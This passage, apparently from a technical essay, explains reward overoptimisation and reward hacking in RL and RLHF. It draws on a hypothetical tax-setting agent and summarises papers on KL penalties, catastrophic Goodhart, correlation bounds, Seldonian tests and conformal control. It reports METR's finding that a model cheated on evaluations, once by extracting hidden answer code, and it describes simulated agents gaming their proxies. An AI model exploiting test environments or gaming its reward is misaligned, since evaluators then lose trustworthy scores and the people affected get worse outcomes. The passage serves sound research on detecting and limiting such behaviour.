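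Tests of finished AI systems can go wrong in a similar way when the scoring is right for ordinary solutions but can be exploited. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

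| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. They concern a test score, not a learned reward, and we can't tell from them why the model cheats. But they illustrate how much a score can depend on whether someone catches the exploits. Counting the detected cheating as success makes the estimate at least 23 times as high. A government that judged an agent only by its welfare scores would be relying on the equivalent of the last row.

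### Collecting judgments where the policy will go

If the trouble arises where data are sparse, an obvious remedy is to collect more data there. In *iterated* reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a policy, ask people to compare its new outputs, refit the reward model and train again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy was a 410-million-parameter language model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, and the researchers repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds.

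Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and refitting the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. However, for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every design still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This is a reason to check a tax agent's trained policy from one year before using it as the starting point for the next.

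Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, try to choose the right outputs to label before the final training begins. They assume that training exactly maximises the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy, and prove that the regret, with the penalty included, is at most

(coverage factor) × (variance of the remaining error on the labelled outputs) / (2β).

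The *coverage factor* is the largest ratio between an output's probability under a relevant policy and its probability of being chosen for labelling. The relevant policies are the trained one, the one that the true reward would have produced, and those trained on mixtures of the learned and true rewards. Bounding this factor is more useful than requiring every output to have at least probability m of being chosen, because outputs that none of these policies would produce hardly matter.

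Nobody knows the true reward in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider all reward functions within a certain distance of the current learned reward. Their method, *envelope sampling*, labels each output with a frequency proportional to the highest probability it would have under any policy trained on one of these functions. In practice, one can draw outputs from a policy trained on the current learned reward and keep the rarer ones more often.

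A simple model in the paper has one good output and many bad ones that the learned reward overrates. In one case, 100 bad outputs together make up 0.1% of what the original policy produces. By the paper's formulas, even after people label 71,000 typical outputs, strong enough training against the corrected reward produces bad outputs at least 10% of the time, with 95% confidence. About 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough to find and correct every bad output with the same confidence. This model favours the method because each label corrects only the output it concerns, whereas real reward models generalise from their examples. But in the paper's experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, corrections based on envelope samples also reduced exploitation of the learned reward, while corrections based on typical outputs did not.

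A government agent could use the same idea without experimenting on the population. It would take the tax schedules that score highest, use its world model to generate the societies they might lead to, and ask the assessors about those societies. In the toy economy, the assessors would see depleted societies before anyone set the low rate. But the method only finds errors within the assumed distance of the current reward, and Dandapanthula and colleagues say that this assumption typically can't be verified. The method also needs a world model that includes the depletion, because assessors can't correct the score of a society they never see.

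## Limiting the damage by staying close to a known policy

Some errors in a learned reward will remain however people collect the labels. Designers can limit the harm from undetected errors by keeping the trained policy close to a reference policy whose results are known, such as current practice.

### What closeness guarantees by itself

Suppose the distribution of outcomes under the new policy is within a KL divergence of κ from the distribution under the reference policy. The earlier limit on forecast errors, without its unnecessary factor of 2, applies to these two distributions as well. If welfare has a range of R, expected welfare falls by at most

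R√(κ/2).

At κ = 0.02, the limit is 10% of the range. It holds however wrong the learned reward is, because the formula doesn't include that reward.

An "outcome" here is a society's whole history. An agent that decides every year can depart a little from the reference policy each time, and these departures add up. If its action probabilities are within κ₁ of the reference policy's in every state, the divergence between histories is at most tκ₁ after t decisions. Averaging over discounted time gives a divergence of at most κ₁/(1 − γ) between the visit frequencies, so discounted welfare falls by at most

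ΔW × √(κ₁/(2(1 − γ))).

At γ = 0.9, a yearly divergence of 0.02 nats allows a loss of 32% of the range. Limiting the loss to 10% requires a yearly divergence of 0.002 nats. However, unlike the action filter, this bound doesn't need a world model, because both policies act in the same real society.

Suppose officials in the toy economy set the middle rate 99% of the time and the low rate 1% of the time. Discounted welfare from the steady state is then 57.0. A new policy that sets the low rate 3% of the time differs from theirs by only 0.013 nats a year, but it raises the chance of depletion within ten years from 10% to 26%. Discounted welfare falls by 4.8, to 52.2, while the bound allows a loss of up to 18.

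For rare disasters, the divergence gives a better limit than this bound. If ruin has a probability of 0.1% under the reference policy, a policy within 0.02 nats of it can raise that to about 1.2% at most. If the reference policy never leads to some outcome, neither does any policy at a finite divergence from it, which rules out new disasters but also new improvements.

The guarantee depends on how good the reference policy is. If the reference policy delivers 60 in the toy economy and the floor is 40, any policy within about 0.16 nats of it also meets the floor. But if current practice delivers only about 27 because officials nearly always set the low rate, no policy within 0.02 nats of it can deliver more than about 34, which is still below the floor. The bound limits gains as well as losses, so an agent that stays close to a bad policy can't improve on it much.

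### When a KL penalty brings no gain

Developers usually keep the new policy close to the known one with the KL penalty described earlier, whose weight is β. They hope that the divergence the penalty still allows will improve people's lives. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

The learned reward of an outcome is v + x, where v is the true utility and x is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if, under the reference policy, the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t as t grows. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*.

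The best policy for the penalised objective multiplies each outcome's reference probability by e^((v + x)/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the error x is independent of utility v, this factor splits into e^(v/β) and e^(x/β), and the distribution of utility shifts upward exactly as it would without error. The error accounts for some of the divergence but doesn't steer the policy toward worse outcomes. For example, if utility and error are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2, then at β = 2 the average learned reward rises by 2.5 and average true utility by 0.5, at a divergence of 0.625 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility has no upper limit, the policy's average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

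With a heavy-tailed error, the average of e^(x/β) is infinite for every β, so the rescaling is impossible and there is no best policy. It is always possible to do better on the objective by making extreme errors slightly more likely. (The average also becomes infinite for an exactly exponential tail once β is small enough. The result for light tails therefore needs slightly thinner tails than Kwa and colleagues state.)

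Suppose the probability of an error above t is t⁻² for every t above 1. Errors above 10⁶ then have a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. A new policy gives them a probability of 0.1% and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats,

and the new errors add at least 0.001 × 10⁶ = 1,000 to the average learned reward. Giving errors above 10⁹ a probability of one in a million also adds at least 1,000, but costs only about 0.00003 nats.

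If true welfare is bounded, the closeness bound limits how far it can differ from welfare under the reference policy, to 10% of its range in the first case and 0.4% in the second. The learned reward can therefore rise without limit while welfare hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is too strong for bounded welfare, since people keep roughly what they had under current practice. The harm is that they gain almost nothing while the learned reward indicates an enormous improvement.

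Such a policy is also hard to recognise from its behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same results, points out that it matches the reference policy almost all the time. A commenter objected that training would have to come across the enormous rewards before it could make them more likely, and that developers could easily spot such rewards as outliers. In response, the post's author changed "impossible" to "difficult". The theorem shows only that these policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues say that which policy training finds depends on the details.

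### Clipping rewards and capping probabilities

Clipping the learned reward to the range of possible utilities removes this failure. If utilities range from 0 to 1, moving 0.1% of the probability can raise the average reward by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can be harmful where the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with the profits of a stock-trading agent, because the agent would ignore the difference between large and huge losses. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume bounded utilities, so this objection doesn't apply to their agent, though it would apply to an agent rewarded for national wealth.

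Errors within the range remain. Suppose current practice leads to a ruinous tax schedule 0.1% of the time, and the learned reward gives that schedule a score of 1 although its true welfare is 0. Every other schedule has a true welfare of 0.6 and a correct score. The table shows the best policy for three sizes of penalty.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of the ruinous schedule | Average learned reward | True welfare |
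|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.7% | 0.603 | 0.596 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 5.2% | 0.621 | 0.569 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 75% | 0.900 | 0.151 |

The learned reward improves at every step, so it can't be used to tell when β has become too small. Fluri and colleagues' result on regularised training covers the general case.

The forum post suggests another remedy, which is to cap how many times more likely any action can become than it is under the reference policy. This resembles a *quantilizer*, Jessica Taylor's 2016 method in which the agent picks at random from the highest-scoring share of what the reference policy might do. With a cap of 10, the probability of the ruinous schedule can't exceed 1%. In the heavy-tailed example, errors above 10⁶ can add at most 0.00002 to the average reward. More generally, expected harm is at most ten times what it is under the reference policy, even if an adversary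 chose the errors. The cap has to apply to whole histories, because ten successive decisions with a cap of 10 each could make a history ten billion times as likely.

### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

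Random samples rarely contain extreme values, so they also used an optimisation method to search for text that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring text they found scored only 2.24, and the language model would write it with probability about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. By contrast, a divergence of 0.02 nats in the heavy-tailed example produced a gain of 1,000.

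The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the two models are small by current standards. The results are reasonable evidence that catastrophic Goodhart didn't limit reward models of this kind. But overoptimisation still occurs with such models, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because the models' errors depend on true utility.

Kwa and colleagues give an example with an unbiased, light-tailed error. True utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then nearly always come from large errors on mediocre outcomes. As one selects for higher scores, average utility approaches a limit of 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it is 1 because mediocre outcomes with higher utility need a smaller error to reach a given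 score.) A tax agent would have the same problem if its reward model were least reliable about mediocre schedules. Guaranteeing improvement therefore requires some assumption about how the learned reward relates to true welfare.

### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the learned reward has a known positive correlation ρ with the true reward across the situations the reference policy visits. This assumption is modest because it allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches, where reward models tend to be least accurate.

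They measure closeness by the χ² (chi-squared) distance between the policies' discounted visit frequencies. If f is the new policy's frequency for each state and action, and f₀ is the reference policy's, then

χ² = Σ (f − f₀)²/f₀.

Let g be the new policy's gain over the reference policy in true reward, and ĝ its gain in learned reward. Both are yearly averages, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. The bound follows in three steps:

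1. After shifting and scaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the learned reward equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ².
2. The new policy's average remainder is the sum of (f − f₀) times the remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ².
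3. Therefore ĝ is at most ρg + √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and rearranging gives

g ≥ (ĝ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ.

Suppose average welfare under current practice is 0.6 a year with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ρ is 0.8. Current practice uses two groups of tax schedules for equal amounts of time, and the new policy uses them 80% and 20% of the time, which gives χ² = 0.36. If the learned reward rises by 0.5 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.175 standard deviations, so average welfare is at least 0.6175 a year. If ρ were 0.5, the bound would be −0.04 standard deviations, which wouldn't guarantee a gain.

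Training can maximise the learned reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The reference policy's lower bound on improvement is exactly zero, so the best policy for this objective has a bound of at least zero and is at least as good as the reference policy. It may be no better, since Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation below 1 there are decision problems where a better policy exists but no policy has a bound above zero.

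The usual penalty uses KL divergence, which grows with the logarithm of how much likelier an outcome becomes. Laidlaw and colleagues use χ², which grows with the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed example, moving 0.1% of the probability gives a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but a χ² of about a million. Their penalty also applies to the situations a policy reaches instead of the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limits on action probabilities can't provide a comparable guarantee in general. When welfare is bounded, such limits do cap the loss, as shown above, but the cap weakens as γ approaches 1.

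They tested these penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the true objective is to minimise total commuting time, and a hand-written proxy, average speed, takes the place of the learned reward. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

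| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions visited | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not given |
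| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the language model, penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent because each answer is a single decision. Its "true" reward came from a larger reward model.

Training without a penalty was worse than the reference policy in every environment. The χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose simulations but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where a KL penalty on the states visited did slightly better, at −10.24. These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward. A government that doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. It would have to estimate ρ from measurements of people's welfare under current practice, and could fall short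 of these figures even with a good estimate.

### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

The bound above isn't the tightest possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation ρ with the learned one, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They find a formula for that worst case:

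g ≥ ρĝ − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − ĝ²).

In the example with ρ = 0.8, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.175 to 0.20 standard deviations. For a positive ĝ, both bounds guarantee a gain exactly when ĝ exceeds √((1 − ρ²)χ²). The new formula matters more for policies too far from the known policy for either bound to guarantee a gain. At ρ = 0.3, ĝ = 0.5 and χ² = 4, the older bound allows a loss of up to 4.7 standard deviations, and the new one allows a loss of up to 1.7.

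The next table compares policies trained with the two methods. All rewards are relative to the reference policy, which scores zero. The second column gives the value of ρ used to calculate the worst case.

| Environment | ρ | Worst case, Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case, Liu and colleagues | True reward, Laidlaw and colleagues | True reward, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
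| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

The worst case improves greatly in all four environments, although the true reward is lower in two of them. Part of the improvement comes from more thorough training of the network that estimates visit frequencies. That training alone raised the older method's worst case in the glucose simulation from −27.5 to −8.8.

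Still, every worst case in the table is negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to match the reference policy. The exact solution can't score below zero, because following the reference policy scores zero. The training must therefore have stopped well short of the best policy for its own objective. A cautious government could keep current practice if the final score is negative.

The huge negative values also show how implausible the worst-case rewards can be. Liu and colleagues fix a reward's mean, standard deviation and correlation under the reference policy, but don't limit its range. A loss of five million standard deviations is impossible if utilities are bounded and vary noticeably under current practice. Bounding utility would make the worst case more realistic, though the simple formula would no longer apply. But the figures are also too optimistic in one way, because they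 leave out situations that the reference policy never visited, where correlation places no limit on the true reward.

Liu and colleagues reduce the pessimism by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. A policy trained under this assumption had a worst-case value of 0.20 in the traffic simulation and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation when calculated with the proxy's features. When calculated with the true reward's features, some of which were missing from training, the values fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore depends on listing every feature that matters. In the pandemic simulation, the missing feature was the political cost of restrictions. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, optimise worst-case regret instead, so a reward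 under which every policy does badly counts less against any one of them.

Choosing ρ is also difficult. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose trained policy had the best worst case, so the values in the table aren't measurements of the real correlation. A cautiously low ρ seems to do little harm in the traffic simulation. A policy trained at ρ = 0.3 had a worst case of −22 when they evaluated it at ρ = 0.9, while a policy trained at 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330. They recommend starting with a moderate value when the correlation is unknown.

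### When the correlation holds only on average

A high correlation with average welfare can hide a complete lack of correlation with a minority's welfare. Suppose 90% of a population belongs to a majority and 10% to a minority. Under current practice, the two groups' utilities vary independently with the same standard deviation, and the learned reward measures only the majority's utility. Its correlation with mean welfare is

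0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.994,

but its correlation with the minority's utility is zero.

With ĝ = 0.5 and χ² = 0.36 as before, Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees that mean welfare rises by at least 0.46 standard deviations. For the minority, the same formula allows a loss of 0.33 standard deviations. Both can happen at once because the majority's gain outweighs the minority's loss in the mean. If the learned reward has a correlation of −0.5 with the minority's utility, as it might if the majority gains at the minority's expense, the possible loss grows to 0.54. The drivers stuck on the ramps in the traffic simulation were in a similar position. They waited so long that total commuting time got worse too, but with somewhat shorter waits, the total could have improved while those drivers were still worse off.

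Designers could measure the correlation separately for each group and require a non-negative bound for all of them. They would need welfare data from every group, and estimates for small groups would be less certain. The requirement may also leave the agent with nothing to do. If the correlation for one group is zero, the formula guarantees that group a non-negative result only when the policy moves exactly in the direction of the learned reward, which makes χ² equal to ĝ². Any other departure from current practice might harm the group.

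The first bound in this section doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to any bounded quantity, including one person's utility. If the new policy's outcomes are within 0.02 nats of the reference policy's, nobody's expected utility falls by more than 10% of its range, even if the reward model leaves that person out. But a loss of that size could halve the utility of someone who has little under current practice, from 0.2 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. To protect that person, designers would have to keep the policy much closer to current practice or set a minimum for each person's utility.

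## Testing a policy against a welfare floor before use

Designers can also test a policy on data before anyone adopts it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call a learning algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a produces from D, and g measures undesirable behaviour, where positive values are unacceptable. For a welfare floor, g is the floor minus the policy's true expected welfare. The constraint applies to the algorithm, so its designer proves once that the algorithm satisfies it, and users only choose g and δ.

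### Choosing and testing on separate data

A typical Seldonian algorithm, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes it, has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate policy, by any method.
3. Use the other part to compute a bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
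4. Return the candidate if the bound meets the floor. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The bound can come from *Hoeffding's inequality*. If welfare lies between 0 and 1 and there are n independent observations, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≥ sample mean − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose the floor is 0.5 per period, the sample mean is 0.55 and the required confidence is 95%. Then √(ln(20)/(2n)) must be at most 0.05, so the number of observations, n, must be at least ln(20)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 600. A sample mean of 0.6 would need about 150 observations, and one of 0.51 would need about 15,000.

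The split matters because, as with learned scores, the policy that looks best often ranks first by luck. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true welfare of 0.49, and each is tested on 600 observations that are either 0 or 1. The highest sample mean will be about 0.556, which is enough to pass. On 600 fresh observations, the same policy would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

Student's t-test can need far fewer observations because it uses the measured spread. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about 46 are enough in the main example. But the t-test assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, and rare disasters can badly violate this assumption. Suppose a policy yields very close to 0.51 in most periods and 0 in 3% of them. Its true mean is 0.495, which is below the floor, but there is a 25% chance that 46 observations include no disaster, and the policy then passes the t-test.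 It would fail a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts 0.18 from the sample mean.

Independent observations are hard to get for a tax policy because consecutive years in one country influence each other. Designers could run the policy 600 times in a simulator, but they would have to add a margin for the simulator's error. If the floor applies to discounted welfare, each observation has to be a whole history.

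Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. They required that a new treatment policy not increase dangerously low blood sugar compared with the initial one. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased it, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data.

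### What passing and failing mean

δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy, which is different from how often a returned policy is unacceptable. Suppose developers test 1,000 policies. Of these, 990 lie just below the floor and pass with a probability of 5% each, while the other ten are good enough to pass every time. About 50 of the 60 approved policies then miss the floor.

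Testing several candidate policies on the same data also weakens the guarantee. Dividing δ by the number of candidates fixes this, as with the action filter. With 20 candidates, the main example needs about 1,200 observations.

"No solution found" means that the algorithm could not show from its data that its candidate meets the floor. With 100 observations, the sample mean must reach 0.62, so a policy with a true welfare of 0.55 could easily fail more than 90% of the time. An algorithm that always answers "no solution found" trivially satisfies the Seldonian constraint. Even strong evidence that one candidate falls short is little evidence about the others. A proof that no policy meets the floor must rule out every possible policy, as the linear problem for individual floors does when its constraints have no solution.

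The formal guarantee counts "no solution found" as a safe result. When this happens, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* suggests that developers might return to the base model. As when the action filter stops, this is safe only if the fallback, here the base model, is safe.

### When a learned model supplies the scores

Suppose a learned model scores welfare and its average score for the candidate may be too high by up to η, for instance because training has steered the policy towards situations that the model overrates. The policy must then clear the floor by a further η:

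sample mean − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) ≥ floor + η.

With η = 0.03, the threshold rises to 0.53, so a policy with a sample mean of 0.55 needs about 3,700 observations to pass instead of 600. With η = 0.05, a policy with that sample mean can't pass at any sample size. More data from the same model shrink the square-root term but don't change η.

Direct reports from people can reduce η. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.1, reports on roughly 70 randomly chosen outcomes would be enough to estimate the average bias to within 0.02, with one-sided 95% confidence. The outcomes must come from the candidate policy, because the bias may be different under current practice. The reports must also measure welfare on the scale used for the floor, which comparisons alone can't do.

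### High-confidence training of language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian procedure to language models, under the name HC-RLHF. The researchers fit a reward model to judgments of helpfulness and a separate *cost model* to judgments of harmfulness. They then train a candidate to maximise the reward, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping

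average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest acceptable average cost. They deliberately make K larger than a single test would require, because training checks the same data many times. The finished candidate then faces a t-test on separate prompts.

The experiments used the small language models Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, which have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on the Alpaca instruction data, then used a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. The main baseline was Safe RLHF, an earlier method that also limits average cost but has no final test.

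With Qwen2-1.5B, τ = 0 and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. This is weak evidence that the safety test works, because every candidate passed and the test never had to reject an unsafe one. Even if the trials were fully independent, zero failures in 30 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%.

In a single LLaMA3.2-3B trial at each of five thresholds, both methods met the limit at τ = 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met it at −9 and −12. GPT-4o-mini also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts.

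| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |

HC-RLHF did better on both criteria, but its lead in harmlessness is modest. It won 46 of the 75 decisive comparisons, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time.

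The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, not true harm. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, a harmful language model can pass the test no matter how many prompts it includes. The average cost, like average welfare, can hide a few severe cases.

In HC-RLHF, a cost limit of zero also doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that push harmful answers' scores up and harmless answers' scores down. HC-RLHF drops these terms and trains only on comparisons, which don't fix a zero point.

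The proof assumes that the estimates are normally distributed and that the mix of prompts is the same in testing and use. If costs are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality could replace the normality assumption, but the mix of prompts may well change as users ask different things. The printed algorithm compares average cost with zero instead of the threshold τ, so the test is too lenient when τ is negative. Subtracting τ from each cost before the test fixes this.

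### Using data to decide how far a policy may move

A failed Seldonian test leaves designers with their old policy, although a smaller change might have been acceptable. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe reference policy π₀ to decide how much of an optimised policy π to adopt. For a limit β, the agent gives each action a probability proportional to

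min(π(action), β × π₀(action)).

Suppose current practice uses tax schedule A 90% of the time and schedule B 10%, while the optimised policy uses A 20% of the time and B 80%. With β = 1, the agent uses B 33% of the time, and with β = 3, it uses B 60% of the time. A small enough β reproduces current practice.

The algorithm starts with a small β and raises it in steps, estimating the average loss at each step by reweighting past outcomes. At β = 3, an outcome under B counts 0.6/0.1 = 6 times and one under A counts 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times. The algorithm adds an allowance for the worst possible next outcome to this estimate and stops before the total exceeds the permitted loss. Large changes to the policy need more data, since only about 60 of 600 past decisions would have used B.

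If loss is 1 minus welfare, a welfare floor of 0.5 permits a loss of at most 0.5. The theorem then guarantees an average welfare of at least 0.5 − 0.5ε, where ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single past observation. At ε = 0.04, the guaranteed minimum is 0.48.

This limit applies to the average loss over possible datasets, so it is weaker than a Seldonian guarantee. Suppose the permitted loss is 0.2 and ε is negligible. An algorithm that produces a policy with a loss of 0.1 nine times out of ten, and a loss of 1 otherwise, has an average loss of 0.19 and satisfies the limit. It exceeds the permitted loss 10% of the time, whereas a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 5% could do so at most 5% of the time.

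In one experiment, a small language model proposed improved sequences in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the control algorithm, the share of proposals that violated the design constraints rose above 80%. The algorithm kept violations near the chosen limits, and moderate limits slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on impossible sequences.

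Prinster and colleagues assume that the reference policy already meets the limit, so a government whose current practice is below the floor can't use the guarantee. They also assume that the distribution of situations the agent faces stays the same, but a tax agent's decisions affect next year's economy. Treating a whole history as one action would avoid this problem, but few countries have many independent histories to learn from. The exact weights in the theorem also require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

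### Choosing social programmes by what can be guaranteed

Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, choose and test on the same data. Their rule selects the policy with the highest value of

estimated welfare − k × standard error.

They set k so that, with about 95% confidence, no policy's estimate exceeds its true welfare by more than k standard errors. The lower bound therefore holds for whichever policy the rule selects. With approximately normal estimates, a single policy fixed in advance would need a k of only 1.64. In their example with adult social programmes, the published figures imply a k of about 3.1, which is larger because the rule searches among many policies without setting data aside.

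The example divides a budget among US programmes evaluated in randomised trials. Welfare is the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government cost. The table compares the rule with choosing the highest estimate.

| Programmes for | Rule | Estimated benefit per dollar | Lower bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults over 25 | Highest estimate | 1.39 | −2.06 |
| Adults over 25 | Highest lower bound | 1.17 | 1.04 |
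| People aged 25 or under | Highest estimate | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| People aged 25 or under | Highest lower bound | 1.64 | 0.78 |

If the floor is a benefit of 1 per dollar, the cautious choice for adults passes. Neither choice for young people passes, although both estimates are well above 1. This is another case where the result is "no solution found" even though good policies may well exist.

The paper's printed budget shares for adults don't match these results. Under those shares, 68% of the budget goes to housing vouchers, which have an estimated benefit of 0.65, so the whole budget would yield about 0.79 per dollar instead of 1.17. Spending everything on the Medicaid programme for single adults would yield 1.16, with a lower bound of about 1.04, so the error is probably in the shares.

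Caution can lower average welfare. In simulations based on a trial of savings methods in Kenya, the cautious rule lost 28% of the best attainable welfare on average, while choosing the option with the highest estimate lost 16%. In simulations based on vaccination incentives in India, the average losses were similar (9% for the cautious rule and 8% for the other), but in the worst 5% of cases the cautious rule lost at least 13% and the other rule at least 32%.

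The guarantee covers only statistical error. Chernozhukov and colleagues take each programme's definition of benefits as given, and note that counting the value of preschool subsidies to parents could raise the estimates for early childhood programmes. A systematic error in measuring benefits requires the same extra margin η as a biased learned score.

### Bounding harm with a cautious hypothesis

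All of these tests need data about what the candidate policy does, and a government can't collect such data by trying a potentially ruinous action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead consider several hypotheses about how the world works. Each hypothesis has a *prior* probability before the data and a *posterior* probability after them, which is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under that hypothesis. Each also gives a probability that an action causes harm. For a tax agent, harm could mean entering a destructive state, so a bound on the probability of harm would exclude gambles with ruin that a condition on expected welfare permits.

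Suppose an agent is considering a low tax rate and may take no action with more than a 5% risk of harm.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mild effects | 90% | 1% |
| Moderate effects | 8% | 4% |
| Depletion | 2% | 90% |

The posterior-weighted average risk is 3%, so an agent that uses the average would approve the rate. If the depletion hypothesis is true, the risk is 90%.

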